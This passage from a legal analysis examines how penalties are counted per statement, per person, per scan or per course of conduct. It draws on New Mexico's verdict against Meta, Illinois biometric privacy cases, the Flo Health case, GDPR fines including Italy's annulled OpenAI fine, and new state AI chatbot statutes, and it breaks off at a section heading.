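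New Mexico's other case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles and used it to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. The state sued in 2021 over what Facebook had told the public about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and whether it enforced its rules equally. On September 25, 2026, jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its executives were wilfully deceptive.

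Hendrix (2026), in *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*, uses the verdict form to explain how the jury counted violations. The jury used one audience size for statements in major news outlets and a smaller one for statements on company channels, such as Facebook's newsroom, executives' own posts, earnings calls and a developer conference.

| Where the statement appeared | Statements | Violations per statement | Violations |
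|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Company channels | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
| Total | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

The larger audience is roughly the population of New Mexico, and the smaller one is an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020. Each resident who used Facebook therefore accounts for 26 violations, and every other resident accounts for 11.

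*Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) attributes the most violations, more than 18.1 million, to statements about Cambridge Analytica. It lists nine of these statements, but the totals fit only if eight of them were in the group that appeared in major news outlets, which gives 18,186,648 violations. The company's efforts to reassure the public after the scandal therefore produced more violations per statement than its posts to its own users did.

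Some news reports give the total as 43,899,725. The extra five violations come from a second set of questions, about unconscionable practices. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) shows that the jury found one such violation in each of the five categories of statements. Counting by category made the claim worth at most $25,000 in September, whereas the first jury's count in March, once per teenager, had made it worth $187.5 million.

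Two press accounts also seem to disagree about which claims succeeded, but both can be true. Hendricks reports that jurors found wilful violations in all five categories, including misinformation. Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026) reports that the state failed to prove Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. Jurors sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions, which matches 26 statements and five findings of unconscionable practices. The three questions the state lost were about individual statements, so it could lose on some statements about removing content and still win on others in the same category.

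### Whether anyone saw the statements

Meta's main objection to the count is that nobody proved the statements reached the people counted. Its lawyer, Matthew Nicholson, told the judge on October 1 that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw, heard or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy* (2026). The state argued that Facebook's public statements had deceived the entire population, including people who did not use Facebook.

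In New Mexico's case against Meta, jurors could count a violation for each New Mexican whom a statement was reasonably expected to reach, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). The state did not have to show that any of those people saw the statement or relied on it. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, considers this way of counting the judgment's most vulnerable point on appeal.

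The rule has some basis in the statute, which defines a deceptive practice as a false or misleading statement that "may, tends to or does" deceive any person. A statement can therefore break the law without fooling anyone. This makes a violation easier for the state to prove, but it may also lower the count. In *Arcadian*, the Labor Department did not have to prove that the hazard reached any particular worker, and Judge Stewart concluded that the hazard was the unit of violation. By the same reasoning, if New Mexico does not have to prove that a statement reached any particular resident, the unit should be the statement. Meta would then have committed 26 violations and owed at most $130,000 for the deceptive statements.

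The state could answer as the Third Circuit did in *Reader's Digest*. Meta had more than $200 billion in revenue last year, so it takes in $130,000 about every 20 seconds. A maximum penalty of $130,000 would not satisfy a court that cares about deterrence.

The Third Circuit was counting letters that the company had actually sent, whereas New Mexico's jury was estimating an audience, and its estimates were generous. Few Facebook users listen to an earnings call, yet each deceptive statement on a company channel counted as 1,386,648 violations. The jury used the estimate of Facebook users in 2020 for all of these statements, although the deceptive statements in the case date from 2010 to 2021. The 2.1 million residents presumably include small children. The rule from *Olson* would have avoided most of these problems by counting only readers and people who responded, but the state would then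 have needed evidence about both for statements that were up to 16 years old by trial.

The March jury followed a stricter rule and could count only people whose use of the platform depended on what they had not been told. Under that rule, the September jury could have counted at most the number of people who had used Facebook in New Mexico. The table below uses the audience figures from the verdict to show how the maximum changes with the unit.

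| Unit | Violations | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Facebook user in New Mexico | 1,386,648 | $6.9 billion |
| Resident of New Mexico | 2,100,000 | $10.5 billion |
| Statement and member of its expected audience | 43,899,720 | $219.5 billion |

If New Mexico's appeals courts adopted the rule from *Jayhill* and counted each resident once, the maximum would fall to less than half of what the judge awarded. They don't have to follow a California decision, but *Jayhill* answered the same question. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, raised it with Knauth and Novak Jones, asking, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" He told them the calculation seemed to involve a lot of duplicate counting.

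The state can also reply to Goldman that someone who hears a false promise about privacy in 2010 and another about hate speech years later has been deceived about two subjects. Counting that person only once would let a company keep deceiving the same public without further penalty. A court could reasonably count each resident once for each of the five categories. That would give at most 10.5 million violations and a maximum penalty of $52.5 billion, which is above the $25 billion award.

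### From $219 billion to $25 billion

The September jury decided only the number of violations. Judge Francis Mathew decided the amount on October 21. He found that the maximum penalty was justified for every violation, which came to $219,498,600,000, and then reduced the total to $25 billion. (The first figure is exactly 43,899,720 times $5,000, so the five unconscionable-practice violations added nothing to it.)

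The award works out to about $569 per violation, but that is the total divided by the count, not an amount the judge chose as a fair penalty for telling one person something false. The two sides also argued mainly about totals. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that at the hearing the state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, or about $800 to $910 per violation, and Meta proposed no more than $3.45 billion, or about $79 per violation. When the count is in the tens of millions, the maximum penalty is so high that neither side expects the court to impose it.

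Mathew explained the award more by what Facebook did than by how many people it reached. He found that the deception was intentional and that the company kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it could not keep them. Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data but notified them about only two apps out of thousands. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* quotes him describing the false statements as "systematically broadcast", which also suggests why he was comfortable with a count based on audiences.

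Meta calls the case a "tax on speech" and says it is confident of winning on appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). It can challenge the count, or argue that the total violates constitutional limits on fines even if the count is right. The day after the ruling, reporters still described an appeal as expected. Attorney General Raúl Torrez also expected one and thinks it could take three or four years. The judgment carries 15% annual interest until Meta pays, or about $3.75 billion a year, so four years of delay would add about $15 billion if Meta lost.

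Other states got far less. Hendricks reports that Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve Cambridge Analytica cases from 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. Those states avoided the risk of a trial, and settling parties do not need to agree on what counts as one violation. Still, the comparison shows how much a state can gain by persuading a jury to accept its count of violations.

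Torrez wants legislators to rewrite the Unfair Practices Act and notes that the $5,000 maximum has not kept up with more than 50 years of inflation. The New Mexico Department of Justice, which he runs, has recommended a "top-to-bottom update" of the state's consumer protection laws. Raising the maximum without defining a violation would make the problem worse. At $10,000 per violation, the September verdict would have allowed a penalty of about $439 billion.

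### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They announced their suits together, but each filed in its own state. The suits allege that ChatGPT harmed both children and adults.

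Arizona says its case is about advertising and public statements as well as the product itself. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* says the deception was about the safety of ChatGPT. That claim resembles the one in New Mexico's second case against Meta. If the court accepted New Mexico's method, it would count OpenAI's deceptive statements and the people in Arizona whom each was likely to reach.

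A state can also claim that the product itself is unfair, for example because its design takes advantage of children. Violations are then naturally counted by user, as they were for New Mexico's teenagers. The state would need to count outputs only if it claimed that particular answers broke the law. A state may make more than one of these claims in the same suit, and the March verdict showed that it may be able to count the same person again under each.

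The nine states may count violations differently, because each has its own statute. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act allows up to $40,000 per violation, but a course of conduct does not become several violations merely because a company repeats it to more than one person. Arizona's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and its penalty clause has no such limit. Suppose a company makes one deceptive statement to a million people in each state. Iowa might recover $40,000, while Arizona could ask for $10 billion if its courts counted each member of the audience, as New Mexico's did.

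Iowa's provision would also make it hard to count outputs separately if they all followed from one policy failure. OpenAI could argue that releasing a flawed model was its course of conduct and that the outputs were repetitions of it. Iowa could reply that harmful answers that differ for each user are not repetitions. The provision seems to have been written for sales pitches and advertisements, where the repeated message is easy to recognise.

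### Why safety claims are easier to count

A state that sues over a company's safety claims needs the text of each claim, evidence that the claim was deceptive, and an estimate of its audience. It does not need to know how many harmful outputs the model produced. Because the company published the claims, the state avoids the difficulty in *Johnson & Johnson*, where nobody could prove what the sales representatives said. The company also probably has good records of how many users it had at the time.

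Harmful outputs are still useful as evidence that the claim was false. Suppose the developer in the running example had written on its website, "Our chatbot never gives instructions for self-harm." One output containing such instructions would disprove that. The state could find one in a user's complaint or test the model until it produced one, without searching 50 million outputs for the rest.

If each of the chatbot's 1,000,000 users counted as one violation, the penalty at $1,000 each would be $1 billion, a hundred times the penalty for counting every harmful output. The March jury's rule would give a lower figure because it would count only users who would not have used the chatbot if they had known the truth. If they were 5% of users, the penalty would be $50 million.

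The number of harmful outputs matters more when the claim is vague. "We work hard to keep our users safe" may be true of a company whose chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 5,000 outputs. "Harmful answers are extremely rare" is more specific, but the parties would still argue about whether a rate of 0.02% of outputs, or 0.25% of users, made it false. These rates would matter only for deciding whether the claim was deceptive. If the jury decided that it was, the penalty would depend on how many people saw the claim.

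Sampling therefore affects the total much less. Two companies that make the same false claim to the same number of people would face the same count, even if one company's model happened to produce half as many harmful outputs as the other's.

The disadvantage of counting the audience is that the count has little to do with who got hurt. In the running example, 997,500 of the 1,000,000 users never received a harmful output. They may have relied on a false claim when they chose the chatbot, which is a real wrong, but a different one from receiving instructions for self-harm. The count also leaves out a woman whose face appears in a fake nude if she never saw the company's claims, even though she might be the person most seriously harmed.

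Making no safety claims might not protect a developer from this kind of suit in New Mexico, where the March jury counted teenagers whom Meta had failed to inform properly. If silence about a known risk is deceptive, a state can count the users who would have stayed away had the company warned them.

The developer's own test results could matter a great deal in such a case, because New Mexico's penalty applies to wilful violations. Warnings from Facebook's employees helped persuade Judge Mathew that the company knew its promises were false. A developer that tests its model before release, finds a harmful answer once in 5,000 outputs and then advertises that the model never gives one would likewise know from the first day that its claim was false.

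## Counting under privacy law, per scan, per person or per course of conduct

Illinois changed how violations are counted under its biometric privacy law without changing the law's duties or the damages for each violation, so the change is the closest thing to an experiment on the unit of violation. The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to get people's written consent before collecting their fingerprints, face scans or similar identifiers, and generally to get consent before disclosing them. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Many of the defendants are employers whose workers clock in by scanning a finger.

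### Illinois counts every scan

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle hamburger restaurant, where she scanned her finger to see her pay slips and use the work computer. She sued because the company had collected her scans for years without the consent BIPA requires. White Castle argued that her claim arose with the first scan after BIPA took effect in 2008, so the time limit for suing had run out. Cothron argued that each scan gave her a new claim with a new deadline.

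The Illinois Supreme Court sided with her 4–3 in 2023. The majority relied on the statute's wording and concluded that violations occur "with every scan or transmission", as quoted in Nixon Peabody's *Certain BIPA claims accrue with each collection* (2023). The statute's verbs are *collect* and *disclose*, and a company does both again each time a worker scans a finger, much as Ebeling cut each mail bag separately. The dissenters thought a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, because the company learns nothing new from later scans of the same finger.

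The ruling on deadlines therefore also affected how much money employees could claim. White Castle estimated that a class of 9,500 current and former employees could claim more than $17 billion, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or nearly 1,800 scans at $1,000 per scan. If the court had counted people instead, the same class could have claimed $9.5 million at $1,000 per person.

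The majority answered that judges need not award the full amount. Inside Class Actions' *New BIPA Claims Accrue With Every Scan or Transmission of Biometric Information* (2023) reports that the decision left trial courts free to choose the damages, up to $5,000 per violation. The Third Circuit had likewise accepted a huge count in *Reader's Digest* because the judge could set a moderate total. But a company deciding whether to settle does not yet know what the judge will award, so the $17 billion still affects the negotiation.

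The discretion mattered in *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, the first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict. In 2022 jurors found 45,600 violations, one for each truck driver in the class, and the judge multiplied that by $5,000 to award $228 million. After *Cothron*, he threw out the award because damages were now discretionary, and ordered a new trial on the amount. The railway settled for $75 million, about $1,600 per driver. The decision that allowed far more violations per driver therefore helped this defendant, though settlements depend on many things besides how violations are counted.

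### One recovery for each person, more or less

In August 2024, the Illinois legislature changed how violations of its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) are counted. A company that collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method more than once now commits a single violation, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains, and the person can get "at most, one recovery".

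Lawyers call this counting per person, but under the amendment's wording, an employer that takes both a fingerprint and a face scan from a worker has collected two identifiers and may owe her twice. For disclosures, the count also depends on who received the data. An employer that sends a worker's fingerprint to one payroll company 1,000 times commits one violation, and one that sends it to three companies commits three.

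The amendment did not say whether it applied to pending lawsuits. Federal trial judges had been applying it only to later claims, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), so employers still faced damages per scan in older cases. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, reversed three of those decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. In Illinois, a new law usually applies to pending cases if it changes remedies, but not if it changes what people must do. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), the court treated the amendment as a change to remedies because it affected only the damages a claimant could get. A worker in an older case can therefore recover $1,000 for negligence and up to $5,000 for an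 intentional violation, however often she clocked in.

This reasoning has an odd consequence. If the amendment changed only the remedy, each scan presumably still breaks the law and still starts a new deadline, as the Illinois Supreme Court held. A worker whose first scan was too long ago to sue over could then sue over last month's scan and collect one award. Illinois would be counting scans to decide whether she is in time and people to decide what she gets. (Illinois's own courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit's reading of Illinois law.)

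The unit of counting can also decide which court hears the case. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026) notes that federal courts may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction over pending BIPA suits. Federal courts can hear many class actions under state law only if more than $5 million is at stake. By White Castle's estimate, damages for three employees' scans would have exceeded that amount. With one $1,000 award per person, a class would need more than 5,000 people to exceed it.

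A change in the number of Illinois lawsuits over those years would be hard to attribute to the unit of counting alone. Two weeks before *Cothron*, the same court had given people five years to bring any BIPA claim, which also raised what employers could owe. By the time the legislature acted, many employers had presumably started asking for consent. The unit's effect on the maximum an employer could owe is clearer. For White Castle, switching from scans to people cut that maximum by a factor of nearly 1,800, although the switch didn't change how safe anyone's fingerprint was.

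### A period tracker with 1.6 million Californian users

California's wiretap law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, allows statutory damages of $5,000 per violation and has no clause like the one Illinois added. *Frasco v. Flo Health* was a case under this law about an app that tracks periods and ovulation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), new users had to complete a survey that asked what they wanted from the app, when their last period started, and how long their periods and cycles usually lasted. The app contained Meta code that sent the company information about users' periods and pregnancies.

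Google, Flo and an analytics company called Flurry settled, but Meta did not. On August 1, 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications without their consent. The verdict established that Meta had broken the law but left the damages to Judge James Donato.

The users asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). Their lawyers estimated the class at 1.4 to 1.6 million Californians, for a total of $7 billion to $8 billion. If each of those four survey answers counted as a separate recording, 1.6 million users could claim $32 billion.

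Counting by person made the case easier to prove. Donato had allowed a class action because users saw the same privacy promises and used an app containing the same code, so the same evidence could decide everyone's claim. Since nobody could skip the survey, each user could point to at least one recording. Counting by transmission would have required records of what each woman entered and when, and would have given Meta a better argument that the women's claims were too different to try together.

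But a count per person could include everyone whose data a company received or only those who file a claim. Courthouse News' *Menstrual app privacy suit nears $56 million payday* (2025) reports that the administrator of the settlements with the other companies expected only about 6% of class members to file a claim. Donato called that rate a failure. Meta would owe $480 million if 6% of the 1.6 million Californians filed claims and it had to pay only them, but $8 billion if it had to pay for everyone whose data it received.

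At a hearing on September 30, 2025, Donato said Meta's objections to the evidence of class size and the claims process were "just not grounded in reality", but he did not rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). Meta was already preparing to appeal. A year later, payment to the women in the class was still unsettled. The court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*, which set a claims deadline of October 15, 2026, said that anyone owed money from the verdict would be told later.

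The other three companies agreed to pay $59.5 million between them. In October 2026 Donato said he would approve the settlement but trimmed the lawyers' fee request, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. The class has 12 to 13 million members nationwide, so the companies are paying less than $5 for each. The comparison with $5,000 is not quite fair, because most of those members live outside California and could not use its wiretap law, but it suggests how much a company can save by settling before a court calculates statutory damages.

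Meta also wanted a stricter jury instruction on intent, and that part of the order bears on harm that happens by chance. Donato had told jurors that someone records a confidential conversation intentionally if they want to, or if they know "to a substantial certainty" that their equipment will record one. The rule comes from the California Supreme Court, which did not want to punish a birdwatcher whose tape of wild birds happens to pick up two poachers talking. A chatbot developer might compare itself to the birdwatcher, but if its own tests had turned up harmful outputs, it knew to a substantial certainty that more would follow. A court would have to decide whether that knowledge is enough when the developer could not know which outputs would be harmful.

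### The European method

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national data protection authority chooses a fine up to a ceiling, rather than multiplying a set amount by the number of violations. The ceiling is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of people's rights over their data or of the basic principles, which include accuracy and transparency. How violations are counted determines how many ceilings apply.

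Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, if a company breaks several provisions through "the same or linked processing operations", the total fine may not exceed the amount specified for the gravest infringement. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, explains how to apply this rule in its Guidelines 04/2022, finalised in 2023. Under them, an authority works through three questions before setting the total fine.

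1. Is there one course of conduct? Operations are linked if a single intention runs through them and they are so close in context, place and time that an outsider would see them as one. The Board warns authorities not to find a link too easily, because that would weaken deterrence. Separate courses of conduct get separate fines, each with its own ceiling.
2. Which provisions did that conduct break? Sometimes one provision already covers everything that is wrong under another, and the authority applies only the first. Otherwise it counts them all.
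3. Does the total fit under the ceiling? The authority sets a fine that reflects all the infringements, then checks it against the maximum for the gravest.

The Guidelines also cover repeated breaches of the same provision, which is closer to the problem of a chatbot. In the Board's example, a company sends marketing emails to groups of people in several waves during one day, without a legal basis, and the Board treats this as one action. Article 83(3) mentions only breaches of several provisions, but the Board extends it to this case because otherwise a company that broke one rule repeatedly would be treated more harshly than a company that broke many rules at once.

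The number of people still matters, because the GDPR requires authorities to consider how many people an infringement affected and how much damage they suffered. The number also mattered in *Arcadian*, but the maximum penalty there was $70,000, while the maximum GDPR fine for a large technology company can reach billions.

### WhatsApp's four fines

Ireland's 2021 decision against WhatsApp is an example of this method, and the argument over the decision shaped the Guidelines. The Irish Data Protection Commission found that WhatsApp had not properly explained what it did with the personal data of its users, or of non-users whose phone numbers it had taken from users' contact lists.

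The Irish authority treated the operations as linked, so Article 83(3) applied. The conduct had broken four transparency provisions: the general principle of transparency, the duty to give information clearly, and separate duties to tell people about the data a company collects from them and the data it gets about them elsewhere.

The Irish authority had read "the amount specified for the gravest infringement", which caps the total fine, as the fine it planned for the worst breach. On that reading the other breaches added nothing to the total, and its draft proposed €30 million to €50 million in all. Other national authorities objected, and the Board ruled that the phrase means the legal maximum. The final decision imposed four fines of €90 million, €75 million, €30 million and €30 million. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports the total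 of €225 million and that the Board had required a significantly higher figure than Ireland first proposed.

The ceiling did not limit the fine, because WhatsApp's owner, Facebook, took in about $86 billion in 2020, and 4% of that is more than $3 billion. The authority also did not calculate the fine by multiplying an amount by the number of WhatsApp users. At BIPA's lower rate of $1,000 per person, the fine would cover roughly a quarter of a million people, a small fraction of WhatsApp's European users.

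The Board's reading makes the grouping of infringements predictable, but it has a weakness too. Where the ceiling is far above any fine the authority would consider, Article 83(3) hardly limits the total, and a company cannot work out in advance what a second or third infringement will cost.

### Italy fines OpenAI, and a court annuls the fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, the Garante found that OpenAI had not reported a data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data, had told people too little about how it used their data, had no system for checking ages, and had not run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

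Every item on the list is a failure by the company, and none is an output. The Garante imposed one fine for all of them together. In March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it affected about 440 users in Italy, according to Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. Counting per person would give about 440 violations. The Garante instead punished the company's failure to notify it of the breach, which is a single omission however many people the bug affected, like Bittner's unfiled report.

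The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had done any of this. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in Europe answers to that country's authority for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no European base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, after the Garante opened formal proceedings but before it decided the case, Ireland recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary as its European base. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland at that point.

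The Garante tried to keep the case by arguing that the transfer applied only to infringements that were still going on, and that OpenAI's were already complete when the Irish company became involved. The Court of Rome rejected this argument because a judge would have to examine the merits just to determine who could investigate. In Illinois, by contrast, a similar choice between one long violation and many short ones decided whether Cothron had sued in time.

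The court did not reach the merits, so it neither approved nor rejected the Garante's way of grouping the failures. Those questions now fall, at least in principle, to the Irish authority.

### When a chatbot invents facts about someone

The Garante's findings did not depend on how often ChatGPT makes false statements about people, but two complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, raise that problem directly. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking everything else ChatGPT might say about the person. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison, but it correctly gave his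 home town and the number and sex of his children.

The GDPR gives some support to each of the three units. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. Read alone, that requirement could support counting every false output, since each contains inaccurate data about a person. The same provision also requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. That duty concerns the system, so a company that has no means of correcting its model breaches it once. Article 16 gives each person a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A company that refuses breaches a duty to that particular person, as in the exception in *Arcadian* for training that differs from worker to worker.

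For a fine, the most natural unit to count is the failure to take reasonable steps, since the number of false outputs depends on how many people ask. The Board's email example also supports grouping, since the emails went out in waves to many different people and still counted as one action. But they all went out on a single day, and the Board looks for closeness in time. An authority could argue that a company that left a known error in place for a year made a new decision during that time, especially if it had refused a request to fix the error.

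Counting per person fits the refusals better. In the Austrian case, the complainant needed to show only that the company would not correct the wrong date, not how many users had seen it. If 300 people asked for corrections and the company refused them all because it could not edit its model, it would have violated 300 people's rights for the same technical reason. Under the Guidelines, an authority would probably treat these violations as linked, so the number of people would increase the fine, but only one maximum would apply.

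The case for counting each output is strongest in private claims, because a second false statement can do damage that the first did not, for example if an employer reads it. European law takes account of that damage without counting violations. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people recover compensation for actual harm and sets no fixed sum per breach. In *GP v juris* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a court should not raise someone's compensation merely because the same processing broke the rules several times.

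The approaches give very different counts in the running example. Suppose that all 10,000 harmful outputs are false statements about 400 real people, and that each of the 2,500 affected users asked about only one of those people. The table applies each law's counting rules to these facts, even where the law itself might not apply.

| Counting rule | Unit | Number | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois before the amendment | Output | 10,000 | $10 million at $1,000 each |
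| Illinois disclosures since 2024 | Person described, for each user told | 2,500 | $2.5 million at $1,000 each |
| The claim against Meta in *Frasco* | Person described | 400 | $400,000 at $1,000 each |
| GDPR, linked conduct | Course of conduct | 1 | One fine, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |

The European rule gives the lowest count but allows the largest total penalty. An authority can therefore group outputs and still deter violations, provided the legislature has set a high maximum penalty.

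The rule in the second row needs care when applied to a chatbot. Illinois groups repeated disclosures of the *same* identifier, and a fingerprint does not change between transmissions. But a model that samples its answers may tell a user once that a man is a murderer and another time that he is a fraudster. A drafter who copied the Illinois wording would have to specify whether those are the same information. If they are not, the number of violations depends partly on how many different claims the model makes up.

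White Castle's employees knew they had scanned their fingers, and their employer had a list of them. People described by a chatbot are harder to count, because someone it has called a murderer may never find out. The Norwegian man found out only because he typed in his own name. A law that compensates each affected person will miss most such people unless the developer has to search its logs for them, which means processing their personal data again.

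## What the new AI statutes say about the unit, and what they leave open

Illinois passed its biometric privacy law years before chatbots were common, and New Mexico's consumer protection law is more than 50 years old. Legislators writing AI statutes since 2025 had good reason to know that one chatbot can give thousands of bad answers, and they could have defined a single violation. Most again wrote "per violation," but a few chose to count by the day, the child or the use of the tool.

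The table shows the main penalty clauses as of December 2026. Several of these laws have not taken effect, so no court has counted violations under them.

| Law | Main duty | Words that set the unit | Amount | Cap on the total | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Keep a self-harm protocol, give notices | "per violation" | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | None | Injured person | January 1, 2026 |
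| California SB 1119 | Protect child users | "per affected child for each" violation | Up to $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | None | Public prosecutors | July 1, 2027, for most duties |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Keep a self-harm protocol, give notices | "for each violation" | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | None | Injured person | January 1, 2027 |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Any duty in the act | "per violation" | $1,000 | $500,000 per operator, unless actual damages are greater | Attorney general | July 1, 2027 |
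| New Hampshire chatbot law | Do not knowingly encourage a child to do certain dangerous things | "per violation" | At least $1,000 | None | Attorney general, after 90 days to cure | January 1, 2026 |
| New York companion law | Keep a self-harm protocol, give notices | "per day for a violation" | Up to $15,000 | None | Attorney general | November 5, 2025 |
| Minnesota nudification law | Do not let users make fake nudes of real people | "for each unlawful access, download, or use" | Up to $500,000 | None | Attorney general | August 1, 2026 |
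| Texas AI governance act | Do not build or deploy AI meant to cause certain harms | Each violation, or each day it continues | $10,000–$12,000 if curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not, $2,000–$40,000 a day if continuing | None | Attorney general, after 60 days to cure | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish safety documents, report incidents | "per violation" | Up to $1 million | None | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
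| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety documents, report incidents | First violation, then each "subsequent violation" | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Avoid banned practices, meet other duties | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other duties | The amount is itself a ceiling | National authorities | August 2, 2025 |
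| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Duties on general-purpose models | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The amount is itself a ceiling | European Commission | August 2, 2026 |

The statutes themselves are the more reliable source for the unit, because summaries often omit it or get it wrong. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* gives the Minnesota penalty as up to $500,000 per violation, which obscures its most unusual feature. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) puts New York's companion penalty at up to $1,000 per violation, but the statute, in the New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025), allows up to $15,000 per day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists statutory damages for California and Washington but not for Oregon, which also has them.

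### Duties about outputs and duties about systems

Most duties in the chatbot laws concern the system rather than its individual outputs. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) forbids anyone to provide an AI companion unless it contains a protocol to take "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. An operator that has such a protocol has not broken this duty merely because a sampled answer got past it, so the number of violations is zero however many harmful outputs there were.

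A duty can name a forbidden output and still apply to the system rather than to each output. SB 243 requires an operator to "institute reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from producing sexual images for a user the operator knows is a minor, so the operator breaks the law by failing to take such measures. A follow-up bill from the same senator, Steve Padilla, proposed to remove the phrase "institute reasonable measures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300*. That would have left a duty to prevent the content, which a single output could have breached.

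Padilla's SB 1119, which became law in September 2026, replaced that clause with a much longer one that still requires only reasonable measures. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must try to prevent with child users. They range from encouraging self-harm to expressing romantic interest and "using excessive praise or flattery". If each output were a violation, a mildly flattering chatbot could commit thousands within hours, and two reviewers would rarely agree on how many.

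Small differences in wording can move a duty from one group towards the other. California requires a protocol "for preventing" self-harm content, which describes the protocol's purpose, while the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires one "that prevents" content encouraging self-harm, which describes its result. An Oregon user could argue that a protocol that let a harmful answer through did not prevent it, so the operator never had the protocol the law requires. The operator would reply that no protocol works every time, so this reading would ban every AI companion, which the legislature cannot have meant. Even if the user won, she would have shown that the protocol was inadequate, which is a single failure however many harmful answers it let through.

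Notices are different because the law requires the operator to show something to a particular user at a particular time. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. Someone who chats for seven hours should see the first notice and two reminders. Chance plays little part, since an operator can run the reminders from an ordinary timer instead of leaving them to the model. If the timer fails, it will probably fail for everyone, and investigators should be able to count the missing notices from the software's records.

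New Hampshire's law comes closest to imposing a duty about single messages. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement Action for Solicitation of Children Through Responsive Generative Communication*, an operator is liable if it directs to a child a communication that encourages sex, drug use, self-harm or violence. Because liability depends on directing a communication, the output is the natural unit. But the operator must know, when it directs the message, that the message is made with the intent to encourage such conduct. Nobody at the company knows about a particular sampled answer when the model produces it.

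In New Hampshire, the attorney general must also send the operator written notice of "each alleged violation and the factual basis thereof" before suing, and then allow 90 days to cure. An estimate from a sample of logs would not satisfy that requirement for outputs nobody has read. Very few outputs may therefore end up being counted, even though New Hampshire's wording most clearly makes the output the unit.

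### SB 243 and the 10,000 harmful outputs

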